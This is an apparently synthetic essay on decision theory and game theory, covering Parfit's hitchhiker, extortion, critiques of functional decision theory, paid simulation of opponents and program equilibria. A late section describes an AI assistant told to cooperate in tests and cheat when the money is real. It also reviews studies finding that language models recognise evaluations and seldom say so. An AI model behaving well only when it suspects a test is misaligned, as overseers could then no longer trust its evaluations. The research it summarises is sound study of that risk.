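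A causal agent knows that once she reaches town, nothing she does can put her back in the desert. She knows she would then refuse to pay, so her promise is a lie and the driver leaves her behind. An evidential agent also dies, but for a slightly different reason. She knows that once she can see the town, paying will give her no new evidence about whether the driver rescued her, only evidence that she will have less money.

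A functional agent pays. Academian and Heighn explain in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that the traveller in the desert is also predicting herself, by running a model of what she will do in town. If her procedure in town leads her to pay, the model gives that answer too, and she can promise truthfully. An updateless agent reaches the same result by choosing the policy "if I am in town, pay" and keeping to it on arrival. Both agents would refuse to pay a driver who stopped at random, because p and f would then be equal.

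The evidential agent changes her decision because she becomes certain that she is safe. Suppose she faints after speaking to the driver in the earlier illustration and wakes blindfolded, not knowing where she is. If she has to decide about the fare before she can look, she pays, because paying raises her estimated chance of having been rescued from 30% to 90%. Once the blindfold comes off and she sees the town, that chance is 100% whether or not she pays, so she refuses.

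A little doubt would make her pay. If abandoned travellers hallucinated a town one time in 1,000, paying would still raise her estimated chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points, which is worth more than 2,000 to her. At one time in 10,000, the increase would be worth about 220, and she would keep the fare. An updateless agent avoids this reversal because it keeps comparing policies using the original 90% and 30%, even after the evidence has settled whether she was rescued.

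Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent may therefore pay to avoid information. In Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, she would pay for a blindfold, because she knows that she will take both boxes if she sees the million, and that the predictor knows this too. They add that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. Many people nevertheless want to pay the driver in the hitchhiker's problem but take both boxes in the transparent one. They suggest that gratitude or the vividness of the money might explain the difference, and conclude that intuitions about such cases are a poor guide.

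### Threats that go only to those who would give in

Predictions can also protect people from extortion. As another illustration, suppose a threatener demands D and will otherwise inflict harm of H, which is larger. He threatens only people whom he expects to give in, and he misjudges each kind of person with probability e. Someone whose policy is to give in receives a threat with probability 1 − e and loses (1 − e)D on average. Someone whose policy is to refuse receives a threat only by mistake, and loses eH. Refusing is the better policy when

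e < D/(D + H).

If D is 100 and H is 1,000, the threshold error rate is about 9%. At 5%, refusers lose 50 on average and those who give in lose 95. At 20%, refusers lose 200 on average and those who give in lose 80.

Causal and evidential agents give in regardless of the error rate, because once the threat has arrived they compare a loss of 100 with a loss of 1,000, and this makes them good targets. Functional and updateless agents refuse when the error rate is below the threshold, even when the threatener has misjudged them and they lose 1,000 as a result.

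Yudkowsky and Soares give a harsher case. A blackmailer's computer program will publish a secret and cost both parties $1,000,000 unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer must be at least 99.9% sure of being paid before it is worth starting the program. In their version she always threatens those who would pay, so refusing is better if she wrongly threatens fewer than 0.1% of refusers. At 0.09%, a refuser loses $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for someone who pays. (They also say that a functional agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but by their own reasoning this should be 0.11%.)

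An honest predictor can exploit an evidential agent without threatening anything. In another of their examples, a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor who never lies and knows whether the rumour is true then sends her a letter. It says that the predictor wrote because either the rumour is false and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the rumour is true and she won't pay. An evidential agent pays, since paying would mean that her house is sound. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites. If one such rumour in ten were true, she would receive the letter nine times in ten, lose $900 on average, and have termites exactly as often as a neighbour who always refused. Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay.

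### When the threatener does not respond to predictions

The case for refusing depends on the threatener leaving refusers alone. If he threatens everyone, or chooses his victims by their wealth, a policy of refusing prevents no threats. A victim then loses 100 by giving in and 1,000 by refusing, so all three theories recommend giving in. A functional agent therefore holds out only against opponents whose behaviour depends on an accurate enough forecast of what the agent will do.

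A victim may not know which kind of threatener she faces. Suppose some threaten everyone they meet and the rest rely on predictions that are wrong 5% of the time. With the same demand and harm as before, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than about 4.8% of threateners ignore predictions. This gives a threatener a reason to show that he ignores them, if he can bear the losses from threats that fail, and it can set off a race to commit first.

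### The bomb and the one-dollar blackmailer

Critics think that functional decision theory goes wrong when it recommends an action whose bad result the agent can already see. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The Left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs one time in a trillion trillion, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person alive and will never meet another predictor. Functional decision theory still recommends taking Left.

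MacAskill says this breaks a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows for certain what each action would lead to should choose the one with the best result. Abram Demski, a defender of updateless decision theory, replied that the action should be judged by the odds that held before the prediction. An agent with a policy of taking Left saves $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases. By the same arithmetic as in the extortion example, this is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Demski compared the objection to a gambler's complaint about a good bet that lost.

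Commenters also pointed out that the hitchhiker who pays violates Guaranteed Payoffs too, because once in town she knows for certain that refusing would leave her better off. This is the strongest reply, since it shows that the principle is not neutral between the decision theories. Anyone who thinks it rational to pay the driver for the functional theorist's reason has already rejected the principle, and the bomb case only makes the consequences of rejecting it worse. MacAskill can still keep the principle by denying that paying is rational.

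Another commenter noted that the example does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, and updateless decision theory recommends that policy. The theory gives the disturbing advice only if the predictor simulated how the agent would react to the bomb.

Vaniver, who works at MIRI, defended the theory with a less extreme case. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, her two dollars against the agent's one, but she pays only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay after losing, so a perfect predictor never pays him. An agent who honours the bet gains 50 cents on average. Honouring the bet is less attractive when the predictor is fallible, because the agent still pays after every loss but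 collects on a win only if she predicts that he would have paid. It is then the better policy only if p, the chance that she predicts payment from an agent who would pay, exceeds f, the chance that she predicts it from one who would not, by more than one-half.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), illustrates the objection with blackmail. A person can escape ruin by paying one dollar, once, to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Schwarz thinks it would be "insane" to refuse on the grounds that refusers seldom face blackmail, since this person is already facing it. But the example needs an extraordinarily accurate predictor, because if ruin costs $1,000,000, functional decision theory recommends refusing only when the error rate is below about one in a million. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other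 accepts.

### What counts as a prediction

In practice, few predictors simulate the people they predict. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She may do better than chance, but she isn't modelling anyone's decision procedure, so functional decision theory seems to treat her forecast as merely correlated with the choice and to recommend two-boxing. MacAskill objects that the theory would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate it.

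Several commenters accepted the conclusion, since an Englishman who takes one box will find it empty if the predictor looks only at nationality. One added that an evidential agent who knows he is English might also two-box, because his choice would tell him nothing more about the prediction. The reply is convincing for nationality, but forecasts in bargaining often rest on evidence that is harder to classify, such as a record of how someone treated earlier partners, which reflects the person's way of deciding but isn't a model of it. Whether a functional agent should resist an extortionist who relies on such records depends on how much they would have differed if the agent's procedure gave a different answer. Functional decision theory has no settled method for working this out.

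Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Logic determines what a decision procedure outputs, so supposing that it gave a different output means supposing something impossible. Schwarz observes that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, and that nobody has a good model of how to reason from such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproven conjectures, some of which must be false. But mathematicians do not yet know which ones are false, whereas an agent using functional decision theory may know quite well what it will do.

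MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one would not. Whether it computes something different or only uses a different notation depends on how one interprets the display. One commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning each output of one corresponds to an output of the other, and that this is all the theory needs. Demski granted that defining the required suppositions is a serious problem, but argued that the updateless theory can avoid it in games with a single player and known probabilities. The hitchhiker and extortion calculations above avoid it in the same way, because p, f and e already specify how the other party treats each kind of person.

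MacAskill also objects that a gradual change from a lesion to a predictor would at some point abruptly reverse the theory's advice. This is less troubling because, as Vaniver noted, any rule for choosing the better of two options will switch abruptly when one overtakes the other, as when a small price rise leads a guest to choose a different hotel.

### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that agents who follow functional decision theory do better, since they leave the desert alive and seldom receive threats. Schwarz replies that whether they do better depends on which people are compared. Among people who have already received a threat, those who pay do better. Anyone looking at two transparent boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both than by taking one, whether or not the million is there. Functional agents do better only if the comparison also counts how their way of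 deciding affects the situations they meet.

For a bargainer, that seems the right thing to count, because much of what is at stake is whether an opponent makes an offer or a threat. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but he doubts that this always holds and denies that it settles which choice is rational. In one of his examples, a man knows having children would make him miserable, but believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so under the theory he should have them. A reader objected that the father and grandfather would have faced the same choice, and that the story becomes contradictory if each is certain to choose as his son does. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between their choices to be only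 probable.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that their theory does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand and not on how it reaches its decisions. They admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz notes that a causal theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the result also depends on what is already in the box. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had agents following the three theories compete in a simulation. Such contests cannot resolve the disagreement, because their results depend on how often the agents meet predictors.

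MacAskill would assess characters and actions separately. Causal decision theory can assess both, so he can say that it is right to become a person who pays drivers and resists blackmail, even though each payment or refusal is the wrong act. Demski responds that a causal agent would then choose to replace its own theory with something like the functional one for future problems, while a functional agent would keep its theory. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious defect in causal decision theory, but some of its defenders accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, presents a revised case for the functional theory.

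Schwarz suggests that a designer could get most of the same benefits by changing what an agent wants. If cheating the driver would make a causal agent feel guilt as bad as losing more than 1,000, she will pay in town, and an expert reader of faces will see that she means it. If pride makes giving in feel worse to a causal agent than losing another 900, he will refuse the demand for 100, so a good predictor will not threaten him. Neither agent has to imagine that logic is different, and both are more like real people than a functional agent is. But pride is less selective than a policy based on the odds. The proud agent still refuses when a threatener ignores predictions, and so loses 1,000, while a functional agent pays 100.

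## Simulating an opponent at a cost

The predictors in Newcomb's problem and its relatives forecast at no cost, and their responses are fixed in advance. A real bargainer would have to decide whether a forecast was worth its cost, and the opponent would take that decision into account. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models this choice. In its games, one player can incur a fixed cost to run a simulation, meaning a copy or model of the other player, and learn exactly what that player will do. The paper was written with software agents in mind, because anyone who has an agent's source code can run it, but the same reasoning applies to any reliable forecast that a bargainer can get at a cost.

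### A trust game with a paid check

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to defect, in which case it pretends to malfunction while Bobble takes the whole $150,000. The payoffs are shown below in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

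| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice gains from trusting the assistant only if it defects less than 20% of the time. Bobble always earns more by cheating a trusting customer, so Alice walks away in every equilibrium.

Bobble now shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer 7 to run it in isolation. She trusts the assistant if it cooperates in this test and walks away if it doesn't. The test cannot make Bobble completely reliable, because if the assistant always cooperated, Alice would save the 7 and trust it without testing, and Bobble would then gain more by cheating her. In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice randomises between testing and trusting without a test, and Bobble randomises between cooperating and cheating, each with odds that leave the other indifferent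 between their two options.

Suppose the assistant defects with probability d. Alice's expected payoff is 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts it blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates it first. These are equal when 100d = 7, so the assistant defects 7% of the time. Alice's expected payoff is then 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 with either option.

Bobble earns 25 whenever the assistant cooperates, because Alice then trusts the assistant whether or not she simulates it first. If the assistant defects, Bobble earns 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates. Cooperating and defecting earn Bobble the same on average if she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6. She therefore simulates with probability 5/6, and Bobble averages 25.

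Without simulation, both would get zero, so simulation gains Alice 16.25 and Bobble 25. With complete trust, they would have gained 50 in total, which is 8.75 more. Alice spends about 5.8 of that difference on simulations, and about 2.9 is lost when she calls off deals after a bad simulation result. Bobble robs her in only about 1.2% of encounters.

The distrustful equilibrium also survives. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, a cooperative assistant is too rare for a simulation to be worth 7, so Alice walks away without running one. Simulation makes trust possible here, but the parties still have to expect it of each other.

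### Why cheaper simulation need not mean more of it

The value of information from simulation is the extra amount the simulator would earn, on average, by knowing the other party's action before choosing her own. In the cooperative equilibrium it is 100d, because simulating saves Alice from losing 100 whenever the assistant would have defected, which happens with probability d. She would always simulate if this value were more than the cost of simulating and never if it were less, so the two must be equal, since she simulates only some of the time.

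When the price changes, Bobble's behaviour therefore has to adjust. Alice's does not, because her odds depend only on what Bobble can earn.

| Cost of simulating | Assistant defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | Often | Never | 0 | 0 |

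Cheaper simulation makes Bobble more reliable but doesn't change how often Alice simulates. In the earlier bluffing example, a heavier penalty likewise left the number of bluffs unchanged. Alice would simulate less often only if Bobble had less to gain by cheating. If that gain were only 50, she would simulate half the time.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Every game has a finite number of breakpoints, costs at which the form of the equilibrium changes, as it does at 20 in this example. Between breakpoints, the simulator can keep the same strategy while the simulated party's strategy changes linearly with the cost.

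### When simulation is free

If somebody paid Alice to simulate Bobble, she would always do so. Bobble would know that she would see its choice before responding, which would make it the Stackelberg leader. It would cooperate, because a leader who defects gets nothing.

When simulation costs exactly zero, the result is less certain. If Alice is sure that Bobble will defect, she neither gains nor loses by simulating, and both can remain stuck with no deal. This equilibrium is fragile. If Bobble might occasionally cooperate by mistake, Alice gains by simulating, and once she does, Bobble does better to cooperate on purpose.

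Being able to simulate an opponent can also harm the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a commitment game in which the simulator chooses up or down and the simulated party chooses left or right. The simulator's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the simulated party plays left, which is better for it whatever the simulator does. The simulator therefore plays down and gets 2, while the simulated party gets 1. If the simulator is sure to simulate before choosing, the simulated party can play right, knowing that the simulator will respond with up. The simulated party then gets 2 and the simulator gets 1.

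She can avoid this by never simulating only if the other party expects her not to. When simulating reduces her payoff by 0.2, the original equilibrium still exists, but there is also a new one in which she simulates half the time and the other party plays right 90% of the time. In the new equilibrium, she averages 0.9 and the other party averages 2. Having the option to simulate could therefore lose her more than half her payoff, even though she is free not to use it and each use takes away only a little.

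Many bargaining problems resemble this game. In the Nash demand game over 100 units, for instance, an opponent who knows that the other player always simulates them will demand 99. This result assumes that the simulator always gives her best response to what she learns. If she could commit to refusing greedy demands even after seeing them, the opponent would lose this advantage.

Subsidised simulation is less clearly bad for the simulator in games like chicken, where two drivers each want the other to swerve. It removes the equilibrium in which the simulated driver swerves, but also the one in which both drivers randomise and sometimes crash. The simulator gains if both drivers would otherwise have randomised.

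### Who gains from simulation

Simulation reliably helps both parties when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated party. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which both parties would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated party could visibly commit to an action. They prove that, except in games with certain payoff ties, allowing simulation creates an equilibrium that both parties prefer to every ordinary one, as long as the amount deducted from the simulator's payoff for simulating is small enough.

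When one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10, and the simulator wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. She loses 0.8 on average if she guesses, but wins every time if she can simulate for free. In the commitment game, by contrast, only the simulated party benefits.

Simulation can hurt both parties if their cooperation depends on a secret. In another of the paper's examples, a woman invites a man to start a company that would earn each of them 100. He would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If she guessed it, she would end up with 200 and he with −10, but a wrong guess would send her to prison, which is worth −999 to her. With 456,976 possible passwords, she has no reason to try, so he can safely join her. But if she could simulate his choice of password for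 less than 100, she would steal the money. He would expect this and decline, so neither would earn the 100.

In some games, a moderate simulation cost gives the best outcome. Suppose a deal would be unfair to the simulator if she never simulated and unfair to the other party if she always did. If either can stay out, the deal may happen only when the cost is moderate. Working out whether simulation would help both parties is computationally hard in general, but easy when the cost is low and no two payoffs are equal.

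### Checks that are sometimes wrong

The model assumes that simulation never errs. As an illustration that goes beyond it, suppose that Alice's check gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the assistant would cooperate or defect. If she always acts on the check, a cooperative assistant earns Bobble 25(1 − e) and a defecting one earns it 150e. Cooperation remains the better choice only while

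150e ≤ 25(1 − e),

which means that e can be at most 1/7, or about 14%. In the terms used for readable dispositions, the hit rate has to be at least six times the false acceptance rate, because cheating a trusting customer pays six times as much as serving her.

Below this limit, Alice can still sometimes trust blindly. With a cost of 7, the same indifference conditions give the following results.

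| Chance that a check is wrong | Alice simulates | Assistant defects | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 7.0% | 16.3 | 25.0 |
| 5% | 88% | 8.6% | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| 10% | 94% | 10.3% | 12.2 | 22.6 |
| 1 in 7 | 100% | 11.8% | 10.2 | 21.4 |

Small errors do modest damage, but cooperation ends suddenly once the error rate passes a limit. At that limit, Alice still has 10.2 to gain from cooperation, but she is already checking every time and can do nothing more to discourage cheating. At any higher error rate, Bobble prefers to defect however Alice mixes trusting, checking and walking away, so Alice walks away.

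Repeating the check might help. If single checks were wrong 20% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority result of three would be wrong only about 10% of the time. But three checks would cost her 21, and at that accuracy they would be worth at most about 16 to her. Repetition doesn't help if every check fails for the same reason. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other party might supply fake source code or change the agent after sharing it. Simulating the wrong program repeatedly would then give the same false answer each time.

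### When the simulator cannot predict the random draw

A perfect copy of an agent may still predict it poorly if the agent bases its choice on a random number that nobody can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns how likely an agent is to choose each action, but not which one it will choose. In rock-paper-scissors, she would learn that a robot plays each move a third of the time, which would not help her choose her own move.

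Their trust game has slightly different numbers. Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for a loan. If they cooperate, Alice and Bob each gain 20. If the robot defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulation costs 2.

Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would hardly turn down the deal over a 1% risk. At a cooperation rate of 85%, trusting the robot is worth 20 × 0.85 − 100 × 0.15 = 2 to her, which just covers the cost of the simulation. Bob can go even lower, because Alice has already paid that cost by the time she sees the odds. She will then trust any robot that gives her an expected gain of zero or more (the model assumes that she settles ties in Bob's favour), so the lowest rate Bob can choose is 100/120, or about 83.3%.

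Bob therefore never sends a robot more reliable than that. Alice foresees that simulating it would leave her 2 worse off, so she doesn't. Bob's robot would defect if unchecked, so she walks away, as she did before simulation was possible. In the 2023 model she could have caught each defection, so Bob gained nothing by giving the robot a small, hidden chance of defecting. Now he loses a deal worth 20 because he can randomise in private, and he would be better off if he could show that the robot had no hidden source of randomness.

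Kovařík and colleagues generalised this result to games in which the simulated agent sees the simulator's move before choosing its own. If the agent never picks a reply when another would be better for both players, letting the simulator learn the probabilities of its replies cannot create an equilibrium that improves on the original game for both. The agent can always make the deal just attractive enough for the simulator to accept, which leaves her no gain to cover the cost of simulating.

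Graded trust can restore the gains. Suppose Alice can also trust the robot partially, perhaps by keeping her money somewhere safer but more heavily taxed, and the robot cannot tell that she has done so. Partial trust brings each of them 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, she loses 25 and Bob gains 25. With a cooperation rate of x, full trust is at least as good for her as partial trust when

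20x − 100(1 − x) ≥ 10x − 25(1 − x),

which means that x has to be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. (The paper gives 88.3%.) If Bob goes below this rate, a simulating Alice switches to partial trust, which costs him more than he gains from the extra defections. He stops at 88.2%, where she expects to make about 5.9. Her next-best option is now worth something, so he has to leave her that much to keep her full trust.

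In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice either simulates the robot or gives partial trust without simulating it. Simulation costs 2 and saves her 25 whenever she would otherwise have given partial trust to the defecting robot, so Bob sends that robot 2/25, or 8%, of the time. Similar calculations show that Alice simulates about 31% of the time, and that Alice and Bob receive average payoffs of about 3.4 and 17.2, respectively.

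Partial trust has to offer a better balance of gain and risk than full trust. Alice could toss a coin between full trust and walking away, which on average would gain her 10 against a cooperator and lose her 50 against a defector. Partial trust improves on the coin toss because she loses only 25 against a defector. Bob must also value full trust enough to protect it, as he does here.

Private randomness also has benefits. A business partner who lets a machine draw his password can safely reveal how the machine works, because knowing that every password is equally likely doesn't help anyone guess it. The partners can then form the joint company that perfect simulation would have prevented. Learning only the odds can also help both parties when they have to coordinate on one of several deals and trust each other to carry it out.

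### Agents that recognise a simulation

All these results assume that the simulated agent cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, or cannot act on the difference. Otherwise Bobble could instruct its assistant to cooperate in tests and defect when the money is real. Suppose the assistant recognises a simulation with probability r and never mistakes a real deal for one. If Alice checks every time, this instruction earns Bobble 150r on average, compared with 25 from cooperating. Defecting this way is more profitable whenever r exceeds 1/6, so an assistant that recognises just one test in five would be enough to end cooperation.

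Uncertainty about whether it is being simulated can also give an agent a direct reason to cooperate. In the model, Bobble fixes the assistant's instructions in advance. Suppose instead that the assistant chooses on the spot, follows causal decision theory and cares only about Bobble's earnings. If it is the copy, cooperating secures a deal worth 25 (assuming the real assistant will cooperate). If it is the real assistant, cooperating gives up 125. It therefore cooperates only if it is at least five-sixths sure it is the copy. The causal agent in Parfit's hitchhiker problem knew she was really in town, so she had no such reason to pay.

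Kovařík and colleagues expected simulations to become harder to disguise as situations grew more complicated and agents more capable. Recent work on language models supports this concern, though it covers safety and ability tests rather than bargaining. By mid-2025, researchers had found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its values and often work out their exact purpose, according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025).

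In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether 746 records came from tests or from ordinary use. They measured how often each model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and each company's newest model did best among that company's models. These figures are closer to an upper limit on what the models notice unprompted, because the researchers told them what to look for.

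A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six models whose internal activity can be inspected. In all six, this activity differed distinguishably between test questions and ordinary requests, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that it knew it was being tested. Inspecting internal activity is not yet a dependable alternative, since Donnelly and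 colleagues tried three kinds of method for detecting unspoken recognition in individual cases and found none reliable.

A recognition rate of 45.5% is well above the one in six that would make cheating profitable for Bobble, but an agent benefits only if it acts on what it recognises. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed. Some of the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review found that strengthening or removing a model's awareness of a test changed how safely it behaved, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Another found that adding or deleting thoughts about being tested had little effect on the answers.

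Better disguise may not solve the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the test environment, which designers can try to remove, from clues in the task itself. Many of the risks it examines arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in ordinary use, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test even in a realistic environment. A bargaining agent might also suspect a test if it received an unusually large offer. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that tests of such models can still be informative but support narrower claims. Alice, for example, could conclude that the assistant cooperates when it may be under observation. That would justify trusting it only with sums no larger than those it handles in ordinary tests.

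## Agents that read each other's decision procedures

Alice could test Bobble's assistant, which could not test her. If both sides can inspect each other, each can make its choice depend on how the other decides. This allows agreements that are otherwise impossible, but the two sides' conditions then refer to each other and may have several solutions or none.

### Conditions that depend on each other

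Gauthier's constrained maximisers already faced the first of these problems, since their dispositions were consistent with both exchanging caps and keeping them. Other conditions cannot be met at all. If Rose says she will do whatever Bill does, and Bill says he will do the opposite of whatever Rose does, no pair of actions fits both statements.

The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided this circle in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971) by putting the conditions on different levels. In his theory of metagames, Bill chooses a policy that gives his response to each of Rose's two actions, so he has four options: always hand over his cap, always keep it, match Rose, or do the opposite. Rose's policy gives her response to each of Bill's four policies, so she has 16.

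Suppose Bill's policy is to match Rose, and Rose's policy is to hand over her cap only if Bill's policy is to match her. They exchange caps and get 2/3 each. If Rose kept her cap, Bill would keep his, and she would get 1/3. If Bill chose any other policy, Rose would keep her cap, and he would get at most 1/3. Neither gains by switching, so these policies form a Nash equilibrium of the metagame.

However, Howard's construction assumes that Bill's action can depend on Rose's and that Rose can see Bill's policy. Two people who choose separately have no way to meet these conditions, but computer programs can provide one.

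### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each party submits a computer program that can read the other's code before it chooses an action. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz used the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs where neither party could gain by replacing its own. His example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Bill and Rose both submit it, they exchange caps. If only one of them submits it, that person keeps their cap. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces this program back to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee and a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard (not Nigel Howard).

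Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result that describes all the payoffs equilibria can produce. Programs can sustain any outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure even if the other tried to punish it.

Many of these outcomes are lopsided. In Filan's (2026) interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes a prisoner's dilemma in which one party always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The constant cooperator then averages 1.8 and the other party 3.4. The constant cooperator cannot do better by changing its program, because the other program would respond to any change by always defecting, and the constant cooperator would then get at most 1. The arrangement would hold even if the favoured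 party cooperated only a third of the time.

Transparency therefore lets the parties enforce an agreement but does not determine which one they choose. In the Nash demand game, every exact division of the 100 was already an equilibrium, and remains one when programs can read each other. Suppose each party submits a program that demands 60 if the other program will accept 40, and otherwise demands 100. The programs can read each other perfectly, but neither will accept 40, so both demand 100 and get nothing.

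Tennenholtz's program also requires the parties to write exactly the same code. An extra space in one of them would make two such programs defect against each other.

### A program that simulates and copies

A more flexible program could run the other party's program and copy whatever it does. But if both parties submit such a program, each starts a simulation of the other, which starts another simulation, and so on, so neither program ever outputs a choice.

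Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem by adding a small random chance of cooperating outright. His program does the following:

1. With probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain of simulations. If ε is 0.05, the chain takes 20 runs on average, and the chance that it lasts more than 100 runs is about 0.6%. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both parties therefore always cooperate, although each program cooperates without first running a simulation only 5% of the time. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's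 last move.

Now suppose the other party submits a program that always defects. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and T the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. The defector gets T when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and P the rest of the time, for an average of εT + (1 − ε)P. This is less than R when

ε < (R − P)/(T − P).

With T, R and P equal to 4, 3 and 1, the limit is 2/3. In the cap exchange it is 1/2.

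A small ε gives defectors little to gain, but it makes the program more vulnerable to errors. Oesterheld's model doesn't include such errors, but if each program misread the result of its simulation 1% of the time, a long chain of simulations would give errors more chances to occur.

| Chance of cooperating outright (ε) | Average number of runs | A constant defector's average | How often each of two copies cooperates, with 1% errors |
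|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.15 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 99% |

Programs can also reason about each other without running each other. One program described in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a logical system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. If the statement "both copies cooperate" were provable, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove that both cooperate. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that this still works if the programs only search for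 proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

Two copies of a program that cooperates by default, and defects only if it can prove that the other will defect, defect against each other, because the same argument now makes their defection provable. This happens even though such a program sounds more trusting than one that needs proof of cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when the two kinds of program meet. The one that needs proof of cooperation defects, and the other cooperates.

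Parties can cooperate without agreeing in advance on whether their programs will use simulation or proof. Oesterheld showed that his simulation-based program and several that search for proofs all cooperate with each other, whereas Tennenholtz's program defects against all of them.

Oesterheld's program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it would gain more by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that this may be wise if a strategic opponent wrote the other program, because the opponent might have chosen at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator.

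Simulation also supports fewer agreements than matching code does, unless the programs have access to the same random numbers. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) designed simulation-based programs that can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem with this access, and proved that no simulation-based programs can reach all of them without it.

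### Seeing only part of the other program

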